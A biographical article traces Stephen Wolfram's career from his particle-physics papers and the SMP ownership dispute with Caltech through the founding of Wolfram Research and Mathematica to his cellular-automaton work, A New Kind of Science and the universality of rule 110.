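# Stephen Wolfram: a professional biography, from particle physics to Wolfram Research

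## Particle physics, the Caltech doctorate and the MacArthur Fellowship, 1973 to 1981

Stephen Wolfram (born in London, 29 August 1959) is a physicist and software designer who has headed Wolfram Research since he founded it in 1987. He worked at the Rutherford Laboratory in England in 1976 and at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States in 1977, studied at Oxford from 1976 to 1978, and took his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1979. He was on the Caltech faculty from 1980 to 1982, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton from 1983 to 1986, and at the University of Illinois as a professor from 1986 to 1988. Most people know him for the program Mathematica and for his work on cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple fixed rules. His first career, in particle physics, began while he was a schoolboy at Eton and was largely over by 1982.

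Theoretical particle physicists in the 1970s mostly worked out what existing theories predicted so that experimenters could check the predictions. In *How We Got Here*, Wolfram says that he did this too and was not looking for a fundamental theory at the time. He worked most on quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks into particles such as protons. Gluons carry this force. In 1973 physicists discovered that the force weakens at very short distances, which made reliable calculations possible at those distances. At larger distances it is so strong that a quark never travels alone.

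When an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, collide at high energy, they can annihilate into a quark and an antiquark that fly apart. Each turns into a narrow spray of ordinary particles (hadrons) called a jet. Sometimes a quark first emits an energetic gluon, which makes a third jet. The detector records only the hadrons, so theorists have to predict how often three jets should appear and find a way to recognise them.

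### Why the algebra needed a computer

Theorists calculate such rates from Feynman diagrams, drawings in which each line and junction stands for a factor in a formula. They multiply the factors, square the result and sum over the particles' spins. For massless quarks, this leaves the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of a product of 4 × 4 matrices. The trace of 2n such matrices expands into 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 1) terms. For a single squared diagram, before any simplification, a quark and antiquark alone give four matrices and therefore 3 terms. Each emitted gluon adds four more matrices, so one gluon gives 105 terms and two gluons give 10,395.

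Diagrams with closed loops are harder to calculate. In his doctoral thesis, *Some Topics in Theoretical High-Energy Physics*, Wolfram (1980) explained that the strong coupling was about 0.2 at the energies then available, too large for the first correction to be enough. The next correction to the total annihilation rate required three-loop calculations and algebraic computer programs, and he and two colleagues had not yet finished it.

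Those programs did computer algebra, which means they manipulated formulas as symbols instead of computing approximate numbers. Given (a + b)², such a program returns a² + 2ab + b², and it works the same way on ten thousand terms. Wolfram (2016) writes in *My Life in Technology* that three physicists met at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in about 1962 and then each tried a different approach. The results were Reduce, written in the language Lisp; ASHMEDAI, in Fortran; and Schoonschip, which Tini Veltman, later a Nobel laureate, wrote in assembly language. Wolfram began using all three in 1976, mostly from a basement terminal room at Oxford. He preferred a fourth system, Macsyma, which ran on a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and which he reached from England over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

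Wolfram thinks that by 1978 he was the world's largest user of computer algebra. Nobody can check that ranking now, but papers from the time show that he used it regularly. In two papers written in 1978, he and his Caltech colleague Geoffrey Fox thanked the MIT group for the use of Macsyma, and the thesis cites a talk he gave on Macsyma tools for Feynman diagrams at the 1979 Macsyma users' conference. Wolfram also says that his reputation as a great calculator was undeserved because the computer did the calculating, but that seeing so many worked examples gave him a sense of what to try next. In 1979 he ran into Macsyma's limits and started designing a replacement, SMP.

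### The early papers

Wolfram's first paper, written when he was 15, gave an incorrect explanation of two experimental results from 1974. Experimenters had found that electron–positron collisions produced more hadrons than expected, and in November they discovered a new particle, the J/ψ. In *Hadronic Electrons?*, Wolfram (1975) proposed that the electron is not a point but has a cloud of gluons with a radius of about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, which would let it take part in strong interactions at high enough energies. He interpreted the new particles as short-lived states of an electron and a positron, and in the abstract he claimed accurate predictions for the rise in hadron production. The right explanation turned out to be a new kind of quark, charm. Wolfram later called the paper "technically a bit weak" and granted that its main idea had not worked out.

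Wolfram left Eton at 16 and spent about six months at the Rutherford Laboratory, where he wrote on neutral weak interactions, the weak-force processes in which particles exchange no electric charge. He spent the summer of 1977 at Argonne, and that year he worked with Babcock and Sivers on how often collisions should produce heavy particles according to QCD. In the typical process, a gluon from one proton interacts with a gluon from the other, and the two turn into a heavy quark and its antiquark. The work was published in 1978, and Wolfram lists it in his own timeline as a "classic paper".

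He also recalls leaving Oxford with ten physics papers, but he had published fewer than that by then. His *Academic Publications* lists seven journal articles before the first item from Caltech, and his timeline places the tenth paper in 1979, after he had moved there. He may have been counting finished manuscripts that were not yet published.

### The Fox–Wolfram moments

At Caltech Wolfram and Fox took up the problem of recognising jets. Earlier methods searched for a jet axis, the direction along which an event lines up best, and then measured how closely the particles kept to it. Fox and Wolfram (1978), in *Observables for the Analysis of Event Shapes in e+ e- Annihilation*, did without an axis. They compared every particle with every other:

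H_l = Σ_{i,j} (|p_i| |p_j| / s) P_l(cos φ_ij)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of particles, including each particle paired with itself. Here |p_i| is the size of a particle's momentum, s is the square of the total energy, φ_ij is the angle between two particles, and P_l is a Legendre polynomial. The first three polynomials are P_0(x) = 1, P_1(x) = x, and P_2(x) = (3x² − 1)/2. The only angles in the formula are those between particles, so rotating the whole event doesn't change the result.

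Take two massless particles flying back to back, each with half the energy. There are four ordered pairs, each with weight 1/4, so H_0 = 1. In H_1 the two self-pairs give +1/4 each and the two cross-pairs −1/4 each, which makes 0. P_2 equals 1 both at 0° and at 180°, so H_2 = 1 and H_2/H_0 = 1. Now take six equal particles along the plus and minus directions of three perpendicular axes. Each pair has weight 1/36. For any one particle, the particle itself and its opposite contribute 1 each to the sum of P_2, while the four at right angles contribute −1/2 each. The total is 0, and so is H_2/H_0. (H_4 comes to 7/12 for the same event and to 0 for a perfectly even sphere, which is why the higher moments are worth having.)

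For any complete event of massless particles, H_0 = 1 because energy is conserved, and H_1 = 0 because momentum is conserved. *Event Topology Classifiers at the Large Hadron Collider* (Prasad, Tripathy and colleagues, 2025) swaps these two values. Checking the two-particle case is enough to show the error.

The moments were useful to theorists because QCD can predict them. Calculations in QCD give infinities when a gluon has almost no energy or travels exactly parallel to its parent quark. A particle with almost no momentum adds almost nothing to H_l, and splitting one particle into two parallel ones doesn't change the sum, so the infinities should cancel. Fox and Wolfram found an average H_2 of about 1 − 1.4α_s, where α_s is the strong coupling. This gives 0.76 at a collision energy of 40 GeV (a proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV), compared with 0.62 for a heavy particle that decays into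 three gluons. Hadron formation blurs the difference, but using a jet simulation by Richard Field and Richard Feynman, they estimated that the distributions separate clearly above about 10 GeV.

Physicists still use the moments to tell events apart by shape. The Belle and Belle II experiments in Japan collide electrons and positrons at 10.58 GeV to make pairs of B mesons, which contain a heavy bottom quark. The B mesons are nearly at rest, so their decay products go off in all directions, whereas the unwanted events with lighter quarks form two jets. Abumusabh, Adachi and colleagues (2026), in *Study of B+ → μ+ νμ decays at Belle and Belle II*, looked for a decay that theory predicts about four times in ten million. They started with 47 variables for rejecting the unwanted events, including 16 modified Fox–Wolfram moments, and trained the final classifier on the 16 best variables of any kind.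 The Belle II selection kept 35.4% of the simulated signal and about one in a million of the jet-like events. Abumusabh, Adachi and colleagues (2025), in *First search for B → Xs ν ν̄ decays*, also used event-shape variables in their classifier, though unassigned photon energy was more useful there. Belle II's software guide *EventShape* lists a paper by Fox and Wolfram as one of two comprehensive introductions.

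### A limit on particle masses

In the theory of the weak force, quarks and leptons (the electron and its relatives) get their masses from the Higgs field, which has a nonzero value even in empty space. The heavier the particle, the stronger its coupling to the field. Politzer and Wolfram (1979), in *Bounds on particle masses in the Weinberg-Salam model*, asked how heavy a quark or lepton could be if the vacuum we live in is to remain the state of lowest energy. They wrote the energy of empty space as a function V(φ) of the field value φ. Its first quantum correction has the form A φ⁴ log(φ²/M²), where M is a reference scale. Force-carrying particles add to A, and quarks and leptons subtract from it, both in proportion to the fourth power of their coupling. If a quark is heavy enough, A becomes negative, and at large φ, V bends downwards and falls below its value in our vacuum.

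The journal abstract gives a limit of about 300 GeV. An erratum followed in May 1979. The copy Wolfram bound into his thesis that autumn has 100 GeV in the abstract but still has 300 GeV in the body, so the lower figure probably comes from the erratum. The top quark, which experimenters found in 1995, has a mass near 173 GeV.

The limit depended on its assumptions. Politzer and Wolfram used the minimal model, in which a single Higgs doublet supplies all the masses, and noted that an extra Higgs field could weaken or remove the limit. They calculated only the first quantum correction and trusted V(φ) only where that correction stays small, so they had to choose a cut-off. The limit also rises with the mass of the Higgs particle, which was unknown until 2012. They also required our vacuum to be the absolute minimum of V. Others had suggested that the universe might be in a higher, metastable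 state that had not yet decayed. Politzer and Wolfram replied that regions of true vacuum would have formed in a hot early universe and quickly spread throughout it.

Later physicists no longer required the vacuum to be an absolute minimum, only that it outlast the present age of the universe. They also learned to calculate V at far higher field values. With a top quark at 173 GeV and a Higgs particle at 125 GeV, their calculations put the standard theory close to the border between stability and metastability, most likely on the metastable side and with an enormous lifetime. The 1979 limit failed, but the argument that heavy quarks destabilise the vacuum is now standard. Even in 1979 it was not Wolfram and Politzer's alone. Linde and Weinberg had already used V to set a lower limit on the Higgs mass, and Maiani, Parisi and Petronzio had reached similar mass limits from a different condition.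 In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram restated the limit as about 200 GeV, which the top quark satisfies.

### Matter, antimatter and the early universe

Wolfram began his work in cosmology by estimating how many undiscovered stable heavy particles should have survived from the early universe. As the universe cools, such particles and their antiparticles annihilate until expansion has spread them too thinly to meet, and the rest survive. He estimated that stable heavy hadrons should still exist at more than one per 10¹² protons and neutrons. Searches had found none, and he concluded that no stable heavy hadrons or charged leptons exist with masses below about 16 GeV. The same method predicts about ten billion times fewer protons than are observed, so something must have left the universe with more matter than antimatter, or kept the two apart.

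In 1980 he and Edward Kolb published a treatment of the first possibility. They had to explain an excess of about one part in 10⁸. Suppose a very heavy particle X decays into two quarks a fraction r of the time and otherwise into an antiquark and a positron. Each quark has baryon number 1/3 and each antiquark −1/3. If the antiparticle of X makes the mirror-image decays with a slightly different fraction r′, each pair leaves behind a baryon number of r − r′. In thermal equilibrium the reverse reactions erase any such surplus, so the universe has to expand too quickly for them to maintain equilibrium. Wolfram wrote in his thesis that extreme heat probably destroys any initial excess, and that a small new one forms as the universe cools. He described the basic idea there as an old one, and later claimed on the timeline to have done the "first complete calculation", in 1980 and 1981. The models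 behind it usually predict that protons decay, which has not been observed in experiments.

According to the timeline, Wolfram also described the "basic phenomenon of inflationary cosmology" in 1980. Inflation is a very brief burst of exponential expansion driven by vacuum energy. The entry is most likely based on "Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking and the Expansion Rate of the Early Universe", another paper he wrote with Kolb that year, and his thesis preface confirms that he had studied cosmological effects of the Higgs mechanism by October 1979. The subject is close to inflation, but cosmologists usually credit the idea to Alan Guth, who used it to explain why the universe is so flat and uniform, and to Alexei Starobinsky, who had a related model in 1980. The claim rests on Wolfram's word, and a paper on the expansion rate falls well short of a theory of inflation.

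### The doctorate and the fellowship

The thesis, *Some Topics in Theoretical High-Energy Physics*, consists of six short papers from June 1978 to October 1979 on the moments, a companion test for events that lie in a plane, the development of jets, the mass limit, the heavy stable particles and the matter excess. Wolfram noted that the fuller versions ran to some 800 typed pages and would have made the thesis "somewhat lengthy". Steven Frautschi and Richard Field advised him. Field chaired the committee, whose other members were Frautschi, Feynman, Peter Goldreich and Frank Sciulli. Wolfram defended the thesis on 19 November 1979, when he was 20, but the title page and Caltech's catalogue have 1980, so sources differ on the year.

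He stayed at Caltech as a faculty member. In June 1981, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Stephen Wolfram*, he became a MacArthur Fellow at 21, with a letter of reference from Feynman. The foundation's description of his work dates from 2017 and focuses on Mathematica and simple programs, so it doesn't show why the selectors chose him. In 1981 they could consider his physics research and the first version of SMP.

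## SMP, two institutes and the founding of Wolfram Research, 1979 to 1990

By 1979 Wolfram's calculations had grown too large for Macsyma. Chris Cole, a Caltech graduate student working on supergravity, had the same problem. Physics Today reported in a May 1983 article on software ownership that Macsyma and Reduce were too slow for their work and could handle only expressions of limited size. Cole partly blamed the computer hardware. While visiting CERN in November 1979, days after finishing his doctorate, Wolfram decided to build his own system and began writing the specification by hand. He first called the system ALGY, then SMP, for Symbolic Manipulation Program.

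### Building SMP

Macsyma and Reduce used Lisp, and Wolfram (2013), in *There Was a Time before Mathematica*, recalls that many people told him it was the only suitable language. Rob Pike, then a physics graduate student and later one of the designers of Go, persuaded him to use C, a newer language from Bell Labs. Cole and Wolfram expected C to make their program faster. They wrote the first lines of code early in 1980 and had a working version in June 1981. By the end of that year SMP had 90,000 lines. Wolfram says that for a while he wrote about a thousand lines a day.

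Richard Feynman came to several of the design meetings and suggested shortcuts for working with the system, but Wolfram considered them "hacky". Feynman also explained how he did integrals and organised his calculations, though Wolfram (2005), in *A Short Talk about Richard Feynman*, doubts that anything directly from him survives in Mathematica. Wolfram also invited people who had worked on other systems to give seminars. When one tired speaker resorted to puns about his program's name, Feynman stood up and said that if this was computer science, it was all nonsense.

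The manual, by Wolfram and Cole (1981), credits six other contributors, including Geoffrey Fox, Wolfram's co-author on the event-shape papers. John Roberts, a chemist who was Caltech's provost from 1980 to 1983, said in the oral history *John D. Roberts* (Roberts and Prud’homme, 1985) that Fox had apparently started the program with a group of students and that Wolfram then joined them. Roberts was repeating what others had told him. Two years earlier, he had written in a letter to *Science*, *Ownership of Computer Program* (Roberts, 1983), that Caltech developed SMP under Wolfram's leadership. The manual's credits fit the other evidence better than Roberts's later account does.

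### Expressions and rules

Everything in SMP was a symbolic expression, a nested structure of symbols that can stand for a formula, a list or a program. Mathematica works the same way but has a cleaner notation, in which `a + b` is short for `Plus[a, b]` and `{a, b}` for `List[a, b]`. Both systems compute by applying transformation rules, which replace any expression that fits a given pattern with another expression. Wolfram had noticed that he kept trying to get Macsyma to do this.

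In Mathematica notation, two rules define the factorial:

`f[0] = 1`

`f[n_] := n f[n-1]`

The pattern `n_` matches anything, and `n` on the right-hand side stands for whatever it matched. A space means multiplication. The first rule doesn't fit `f[3]` because 3 is not 0. The second fits with n = 3 and gives `3 f[2]`. The same rule turns `f[2]` into `2 f[1]` and `f[1]` into `1 f[0]`, so the expression becomes 3 × 2 × 1 × `f[0]`. Both rules fit `f[0]`, but Mathematica tries the more specific one first, which replaces `f[0]` with 1. It then multiplies to get 6 and stops because no rule applies to 6.

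With `:=`, the system leaves the right-hand side unevaluated until it uses the rule. With a plain `=`, it would evaluate that side immediately, so if `n` already had the value 5, it would store `5 f[4]` as the result for every n.

Without the first rule, the replacements would never end, because `f[0]` would become `0 f[-1]`, and so on. Wolfram wanted SMP to avoid this, so it stopped repeatedly to simplify what it had so far, found the factor 0 and returned 0. He added settings to control this, but people found them too hard to understand, and he says nobody used them.

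He also admits to plainer mistakes, such as storing all of SMP's numbers in floating point, the format computers use for approximate arithmetic. He did this because Tini Veltman had told him that processors handled it faster. It was an odd choice for a program meant to be exact, because floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits, so 1/3 comes out slightly wrong and very large whole numbers lose their last digits.

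A subtler error came from treating functions and lists as one thing. If `v` is a list, `v[2]` picks out its second element, which looks like a function `v` applied to 2. Wolfram therefore made a function a kind of list whose index could be any symbol. This worked well for a matrix, where `m[1,1]` and `m[1][1]` both mean the first element of the first row. But for a function of two arguments, users only sometimes wanted `f[x,y]` and `f[x][y]` to mean the same, so he had to add a setting to every function to control whether they did. About five years after the release, he read "Marks are the enigma of SMP" in a training manual and recognised it as a sign of a design mistake. A mark was a symbol needed in certain function definitions.

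### The dispute with Caltech

Wolfram wanted to sell SMP to pay for the people working on it. He asked Lee Stam, Caltech's patent officer, how to do this. Wolfram recalls that Stam checked the university's rules and told him that Caltech claimed no copyrights, that software fell under copyright, and that he was free to start a company. Cole and the physicist Barry Barish also told Physics Today that Stam had advised them to find or set up an outside company. According to Roberts, Stam later denied it.

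In the summer of 1981 the authors and Barish signed their rights over to the new Computer Mathematics Corporation. They owned half of it, and a company headed by the businessman Alex Jacobson owned the other half. Late that year Roberts turned down a licence that Stam had negotiated with them, saying that Caltech first had to find out whether the Department of Energy had helped to pay for the work. The university's general counsel interviewed the people involved and found that it had, and Roberts concluded that Caltech held the copyright. Caltech's policy left copyright with authors except in research under contract to a sponsor, an exception Wolfram does not mention when he recalls the rules. Fox said that the department's grant had covered all the computer time, which he estimated at about half the support. The department claimed only the right to use SMP, and its programme officer said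 that the program belonged to Caltech.

Early in 1982, while the talks continued, Caltech published a new policy that gave it the copyright in work from specifically funded projects. By then the main obstacle was conflict of interest, because Caltech did not want to license a program to a company that its faculty partly owned. In May it told Wolfram to sell his shares. Barish, who had the same choice, sold his for $111,500, payable if the company made a profit. Wolfram's resignation took effect on 31 October 1982, and Caltech signed a licence with the company that month. The royalties were to go to high-energy physics research, with nothing for the authors. Caltech also refused to let Wolfram take SMP with him for academic research. He told the magazine that he took a copy anyway.

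Wolfram remembers the affair as "scurrilous" and says someone offered to approve the deal in return for a cut. He doesn't say who, and neither Roberts nor the magazine mentions such an offer. In 2013 he ran into Roberts, by then nearly 95, at the Caltech faculty club and came away with a new explanation. By this account, Arnold Beckman, the chairman of the trustees and founder of Beckman Instruments, was angry that a machine invented by the biologist Lee Hood had gone to a start-up, Applied Biosystems. Beckman told the administration to stop inventions from leaving the campus, and SMP happened to be the one it was dealing with at the time.

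Roberts confirmed some of this in a 1985 interview. He described Beckman as furious about the machine and the trustees as "up in arms" about conflicts of interest, but he mentioned no order from Beckman. He also said he had told Hood not to hold shares in Applied Biosystems, so Wolfram was not the only one to face the rule. Roberts conceded that the bylaws, last revised in 1962, were unclear about software. He complained that Marvin Goldberger, Caltech's president, tended to agree with whoever had spoken to him last, and that both Wolfram and Murray Gell-Mann, who took Wolfram's side, made use of this.

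The other contemporary report, Gina Kolata's "Caltech Torn by Dispute Over Software", appeared in *Science* on 27 May 1983. Roberts replied that it was incomplete and in places inaccurate, as he expected of an article researched largely by long-distance telephone. Caltech probably had the stronger claim to ownership because of the federal money. Wolfram still had reason to feel badly treated, since three people remembered encouragement from the patent officer and the policy changed during the talks. Wolfram says the new policy hurt Caltech's recruiting in computer science for years. Caltech now gives up its claim to software that employees write outside their duties, on their own time and without Caltech facilities.

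### Losing control of the first company

Wolfram didn't think he knew how to run a company, so he brought in a chief executive about twice his age, most likely Jacobson. They soon disagreed over the chief executive's plan to build a computer to run SMP, with two processors running one instruction apart so that the second could be halted if the first hit missing memory. Wolfram thought this was mad. He had seen a prototype of the Sun workstation at Stanford and expected it to beat anything they could make. The company then merged with a start-up working on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and became Inference Corporation. SMP sold for about $40,000 a copy and brought in the money, but the venture capitalists believed in expert systems. Wolfram stopped working on SMP in 1983. Inference went through many rounds of investment and eventually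 went public, without much distinction by Wolfram's account.

In 1983 he told Physics Today that he had at least learned to settle in advance what a university could own. He draws no explicit lesson about investors, but when he started his second company, he made himself chief executive and funded it with his own money.

### Princeton, Feynman's letter and Illinois

The Institute for Advanced Study was an easy place for Wolfram to go after Caltech. Its director told him that it had "given away the computer" after the death of John von Neumann, who had built one there, so it could hardly worry about intellectual property. Wolfram worked mainly on cellular automata and consulted for technology companies. He also hired some young programmers to write a C interpreter, but it flopped.

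In October 1984 Wolfram attended the first workshop for what became the Santa Fe Institute. In *My Part in an Origin Story*, he describes a couple of dozen men, most of them in their sixties, planning a great interdisciplinary university. Wolfram, then 25, asked what they would do if they raised a few million dollars instead of two billion. He proposed concentrating on complex systems, the study of how many simple parts produce complicated behaviour. George Cowan, who ran the meeting, later asked whether he would like to direct the research, but by then Wolfram had committed to founding his own institute.

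Wolfram wrote to Feynman in 1985 about his plan for an institute to study complexity. According to the blog post *You don't understand "ordinary people"* (2010), he felt that the Institute for Advanced Study was treating him "increasingly badly". Another post, *Stupid fools* (2013), reproduces Feynman's reply of 14 October 1985 in full. Feynman saw nothing in the organisation of science that held back research on complexity, and no need for a special institution. He also warned that Wolfram would be "administering" the environment he created, not working in it. He expected Wolfram to be bad at this, because ordinary people would seem to him "stupid fools" and he would have no patience with them. He advised Wolfram to do research with as little contact with non-technical people as possible.

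Wolfram went ahead and in effect took bids from universities. The University of Illinois won, partly because it hoped he would help it get money from the Beckman Foundation, Arnold Beckman's charity, which Wolfram says he did. His Center for Complex Systems Research opened in the summer of 1986, and he arrived in August. Within a few weeks he was starting to think it was "all a big mistake", because he spent his time managing and raising funds and did no science. Feynman had been right about the institute, but his claim that Wolfram could not succeed as an administrator is less obviously right, since Wolfram has run a company since 1987.

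### Mathematica

Wolfram's new plan was to build the best tools he could and do the science himself. A good program would sell, because personal computers would soon be able to run it, and the sales would pay for a place where he could work as he liked. He decided on this in late August 1986, and the first code dates from October. As with SMP, he wrote the manual while he designed the system, because he believed that if he couldn't explain something clearly, the design was probably wrong.

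Wolfram kept SMP's symbolic expressions and transformation rules in Mathematica, but none of its code. He separated functions from lists, which SMP had merged, and gave most functions English names in place of abbreviations such as `Mei` and `Uspb`. SMP users had to express nearly everything as rules, but Mathematica users could also write step-by-step procedures, as in C, or apply functions to whole lists, as in the older language APL. Mathematica covered numerical work and graphics as well as algebra, and could calculate with numbers of any length.

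The launch press releases, which Christensen (1988) reprinted in *Sun-Symbolic-Math Digest v1n8*, describe a program in two parts. The kernel does the calculations and works the same way on every type of computer. The front end handles what the user types and sees, and can run on a different machine, so someone with a small computer could use a kernel on a supercomputer over the telephone. On the Macintosh, the front end offered notebooks, documents that mix text and pictures with live input. A reader could run a calculation embedded in an explanation, then change the input and run it again.

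Wolfram was the main designer and wrote much of the original core code, but the releases list seven other developers and their contributions. Theodore Gray wrote the Macintosh front end. Henry Cejtin wrote the final versions of many central parts and was largely responsible for splitting the kernel from the front end. Daniel Grayson, a mathematician at Illinois, programmed many of the mathematical algorithms, and Jerry Keiper programmed many of the numerical ones. Roman Maeder wrote the code for integration and for factoring polynomials. Stephen Omohundro wrote the three-dimensional graphics, and David Ballman wrote the links to outside programs.

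In *An Incomplete History of Wolfram Research*, a joking account for Wolfram's fiftieth birthday, Daniel Lichtblau (2018) wrote that early Mathematica had "some of the worst software engineering on the planet". He joined the company in 1991 and called himself its most experienced explorer of the kernel code, so the joke probably has some truth to it. He also doubted that Wolfram often wrote a thousand lines of code a day, though "only by a modest factor".

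Wolfram planned to sell the program mainly through computer manufacturers, as Adobe did with its printing language PostScript. Steve Jobs, who had left Apple and founded NeXT, was the first to sign, and agreed to include Mathematica with every NeXT computer. The program had been called Omega, Polymath and Technique. Wolfram had thought of "Mathematica" but found it ponderous, and Jobs talked him into it. Sun, Silicon Graphics, IBM and others also agreed to distribute it.

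Mathematica 1.0 came out on 23 June 1988, at an event in Santa Clara, California, where Jobs spoke. It cost $495 for the Macintosh and $795 for the Macintosh II. A copy of SMP had cost about eighty times as much as the Macintosh version and needed a computer worth a few hundred thousand dollars. Ordinary PCs of the time couldn't run Mathematica because it needed about two megabytes of memory and their operating system allowed only 640 kilobytes. Four days after the launch, the Los Angeles Times article *New Computer Program Puts Higher Math Within Reach of Everyone* called Mathematica "lightning fast".

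### Founding and ownership

Some sources date the company to 1986 and others to 1987. Wolfram founded Wolfram Research, Inc. in 1987, according to both his timeline and the 1988 press release. The earlier date probably refers to Mathematica, which he began in 1986. Accounts also differ on who founded the company. The press release names Wolfram and "the seven other scientists and mathematicians who built Mathematica" as the founders, whereas Wolfram Research's *About Wolfram* now names only him. Lichtblau calls him the principal founder, which fits both the release and the fact that Wolfram supplied the money.

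All the early figures come from the company or from Wolfram himself. The release lists 25 employees in June 1988. Stephen Wolfram's timeline lists 100 employees, $10 million in annual revenue and 100,000 Mathematica users for 1990.

Wolfram considered selling shares to the public in the early 1990s but never did, and in 2016 he said that the company had no investors apart from himself. He therefore had no outside shareholders to persuade when he stepped back to do science in 1991, or when he later paid for projects that his managers doubted. He expected to step back for a year at most, but it turned out to be more than ten. He remained chief executive throughout, working at a distance, and half expected to be ousted, but never was. Lichtblau remembers that the arrangement was hard on the staff, who went more than three years in the 1990s without a new version while the sales department kept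 the company in business.

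## Cellular automata, A New Kind of Science and the Physics Project, 1981 to 2026

In 1981, while he was arguing with Caltech over SMP, Wolfram took a break from particle physics to do "something fun". He had long wondered how complicated things come about in nature, so he tried the simplest model he could invent, a row of 0s and 1s with a fixed rule for changing them. He recalls being fairly sure that nothing interesting would happen.

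### Elementary rules and rule 30

A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update together at each step. Each cell's new value depends only on its own old value and those of its near neighbours. Wolfram concentrated on what he called elementary automata, in which each cell is either 0 or 1 and the only neighbours that matter are those immediately to its left and right. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them by listing the eight outputs in a fixed order and reading the result as a binary number.

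| Old left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Binary 00011110 is 30. The same rule has a short formula: new cell = left XOR (centre OR right). OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Starting from a single 1 with 0s on both sides, the first four rows are:

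```
   1
  111
 11001
1101111
```

The middle cell of the third row has 1, 1, 1 above it. The OR gives 1, and 1 XOR 1 is 0. Further down, regular stripes form along the left edge, but the rest looks random. The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and Wolfram could find no pattern in it using methods from physics, statistics and cryptography. John Milnor and William Thurston, two of the leading mathematicians of the time, also took an interest in his automata and by his account could prove almost nothing about them. In 2019 he offered prizes for answers to three questions about the column, including whether it ever starts to repeat.

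Cellular automata were about thirty years old by then. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam had introduced them, and von Neumann used a two-dimensional one to show that a machine could reproduce itself if it carried a blueprint that it both followed and copied. Around 1970 John Conway invented the Game of Life, in which a simple rule on a square grid produces shapes that move, collide and multiply. The physicist Steven Weinberg, reviewing Wolfram's later book in The New York Review of Books, wrote that a group under Edward Fredkin at MIT had studied automata for decades. Fredkin thought the universe might be a cellular automaton.

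In a hostile review titled *A Rare Blend of Monster Raving Egomania and Utter Batshit Insanity*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi names eleven people besides Wolfram who helped to revive the study of cellular automata around 1980. Shalizi is not a neutral witness, since lawyers for Wolfram Research once threatened to sue him, as he discloses in his opening lines. Wolfram's first paper on automata, "Statistical Mechanics of Cellular Automata", came out in 1983. In it he introduced his numbering of the rules, which Shalizi grants is useful, and measured the disorder of the patterns that different rules produce, much as a physicist would for a gas.

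### Classes of behaviour and computational irreducibility

In 1984 Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by their long-run behaviour. Class 1 automata settle into a uniform state, and class 2 automata into fixed or repeating structures. Class 3 automata, such as rule 30, go on looking random. In class 4, which includes rule 110, localised structures move about and interact in complicated ways without settling down. Wolfram guessed that class 4 automata would be universal, meaning that with the right starting state they could carry out any computation. This led him to pick out rule 110, which did turn out to be universal. Shalizi calls the scheme "basically worthless" because nobody, including Wolfram, managed to make it precise, but that seems too harsh given that it led Wolfram to rule 110.

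The same year, while writing an article for Scientific American, he coined the term "computational irreducibility". It describes a process whose outcome nobody can find faster than by running it step by step. Rule 90 (new cell = left XOR right), by contrast, has a shortcut. From a single 1 it draws an intricate nested pattern, which is Pascal's triangle with a 1 for every odd number and a 0 for every even one. A formula therefore gives any cell in the millionth row without the rows before it. Wolfram thinks rule 30 has no such shortcut, but his evidence was not a proof, only that he and others had looked for one and failed. The case is stronger for universal systems, because Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

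In 1985, as a consultant to the computer maker Thinking Machines, Wolfram also put automata to practical use by simulating fluids as many particles that hop around a grid and collide according to simple rules. Averaged over many particles, the motion looks like ordinary fluid flow. Shalizi calls the resulting 1986 paper a very important contribution, but complains that Wolfram filed for a patent on a related idea that was already commonplace.

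### Ten years on a book

When Wolfram stepped back from his company in 1991, he planned a book of about 150 pages. He worked on it from early evening until about six in the morning, running his experiments in Mathematica. On a good day he finished a page. People kept suggesting other things to look at, so he stopped discussing the project with anyone but his research assistants. He tested many kinds of simple program besides cellular automata, including ones without a grid or simultaneous updating, and kept finding complicated behaviour where he had expected none.

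Wolfram published *A New Kind of Science* on 14 May 2002 through his own publishing company, without outside peer review. The book had 1,280 pages, including about 350 pages of notes in small print. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that the first printing of 50,000 copies sold out at $44.95 each.

### The Principle of Computational Equivalence and rule 110

Wolfram's main claim in *A New Kind of Science*, which he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, is that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. If this is right, a turbulent stream, rule 110 and a human brain all have the same computing power. He uses the principle to explain computational irreducibility. We can predict a process's outcome faster than the process reaches it only if our methods are more sophisticated than the process, and by the principle they usually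 aren't.

His argument for it is largely experimental. In the book, he observes that in nearly every kind of system he tried, quite simple rules already gave highly complex behaviour, and more complicated rules added little. He takes this to mean that systems soon reach a ceiling, which is universality. To support that, he needed a very simple system that was provably universal. In 1970 Alvy Ray Smith had described a universal one-dimensional automaton with 18 values per cell, and in 1989 Kristian Lindgren and Mats Nordahl reduced that to seven. Rule 110 uses only two values, 0 and 1. A cell at 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, and a cell at 1 stays at 1 unless both neighbours are 1.

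Matthew Cook, a young mathematician working for Wolfram, proved that rule 110 is universal. From suitable starting states, the rule produces gliders, small patterns that travel across a repeating background and change when they collide. Cook arranged them to imitate a cyclic tag system, a string of 0s and 1s with a list of blocks used in rotation. At each step the system deletes the first symbol of the string and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current block to the end. With the blocks 10 and 0, the string 11 becomes 110, then 100, then 0010. Cyclic tag systems can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so rule 110 can too.

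The construction needs an infinite repeating pattern on both sides. According to the Esolang wiki article *Rule 110*, nobody knows whether the rule is universal from a finite start. Cook's version was also extremely slow, because the known ways of running a Turing machine on a tag system took exponentially many steps. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods eliminated this exponential slowdown in 2006.

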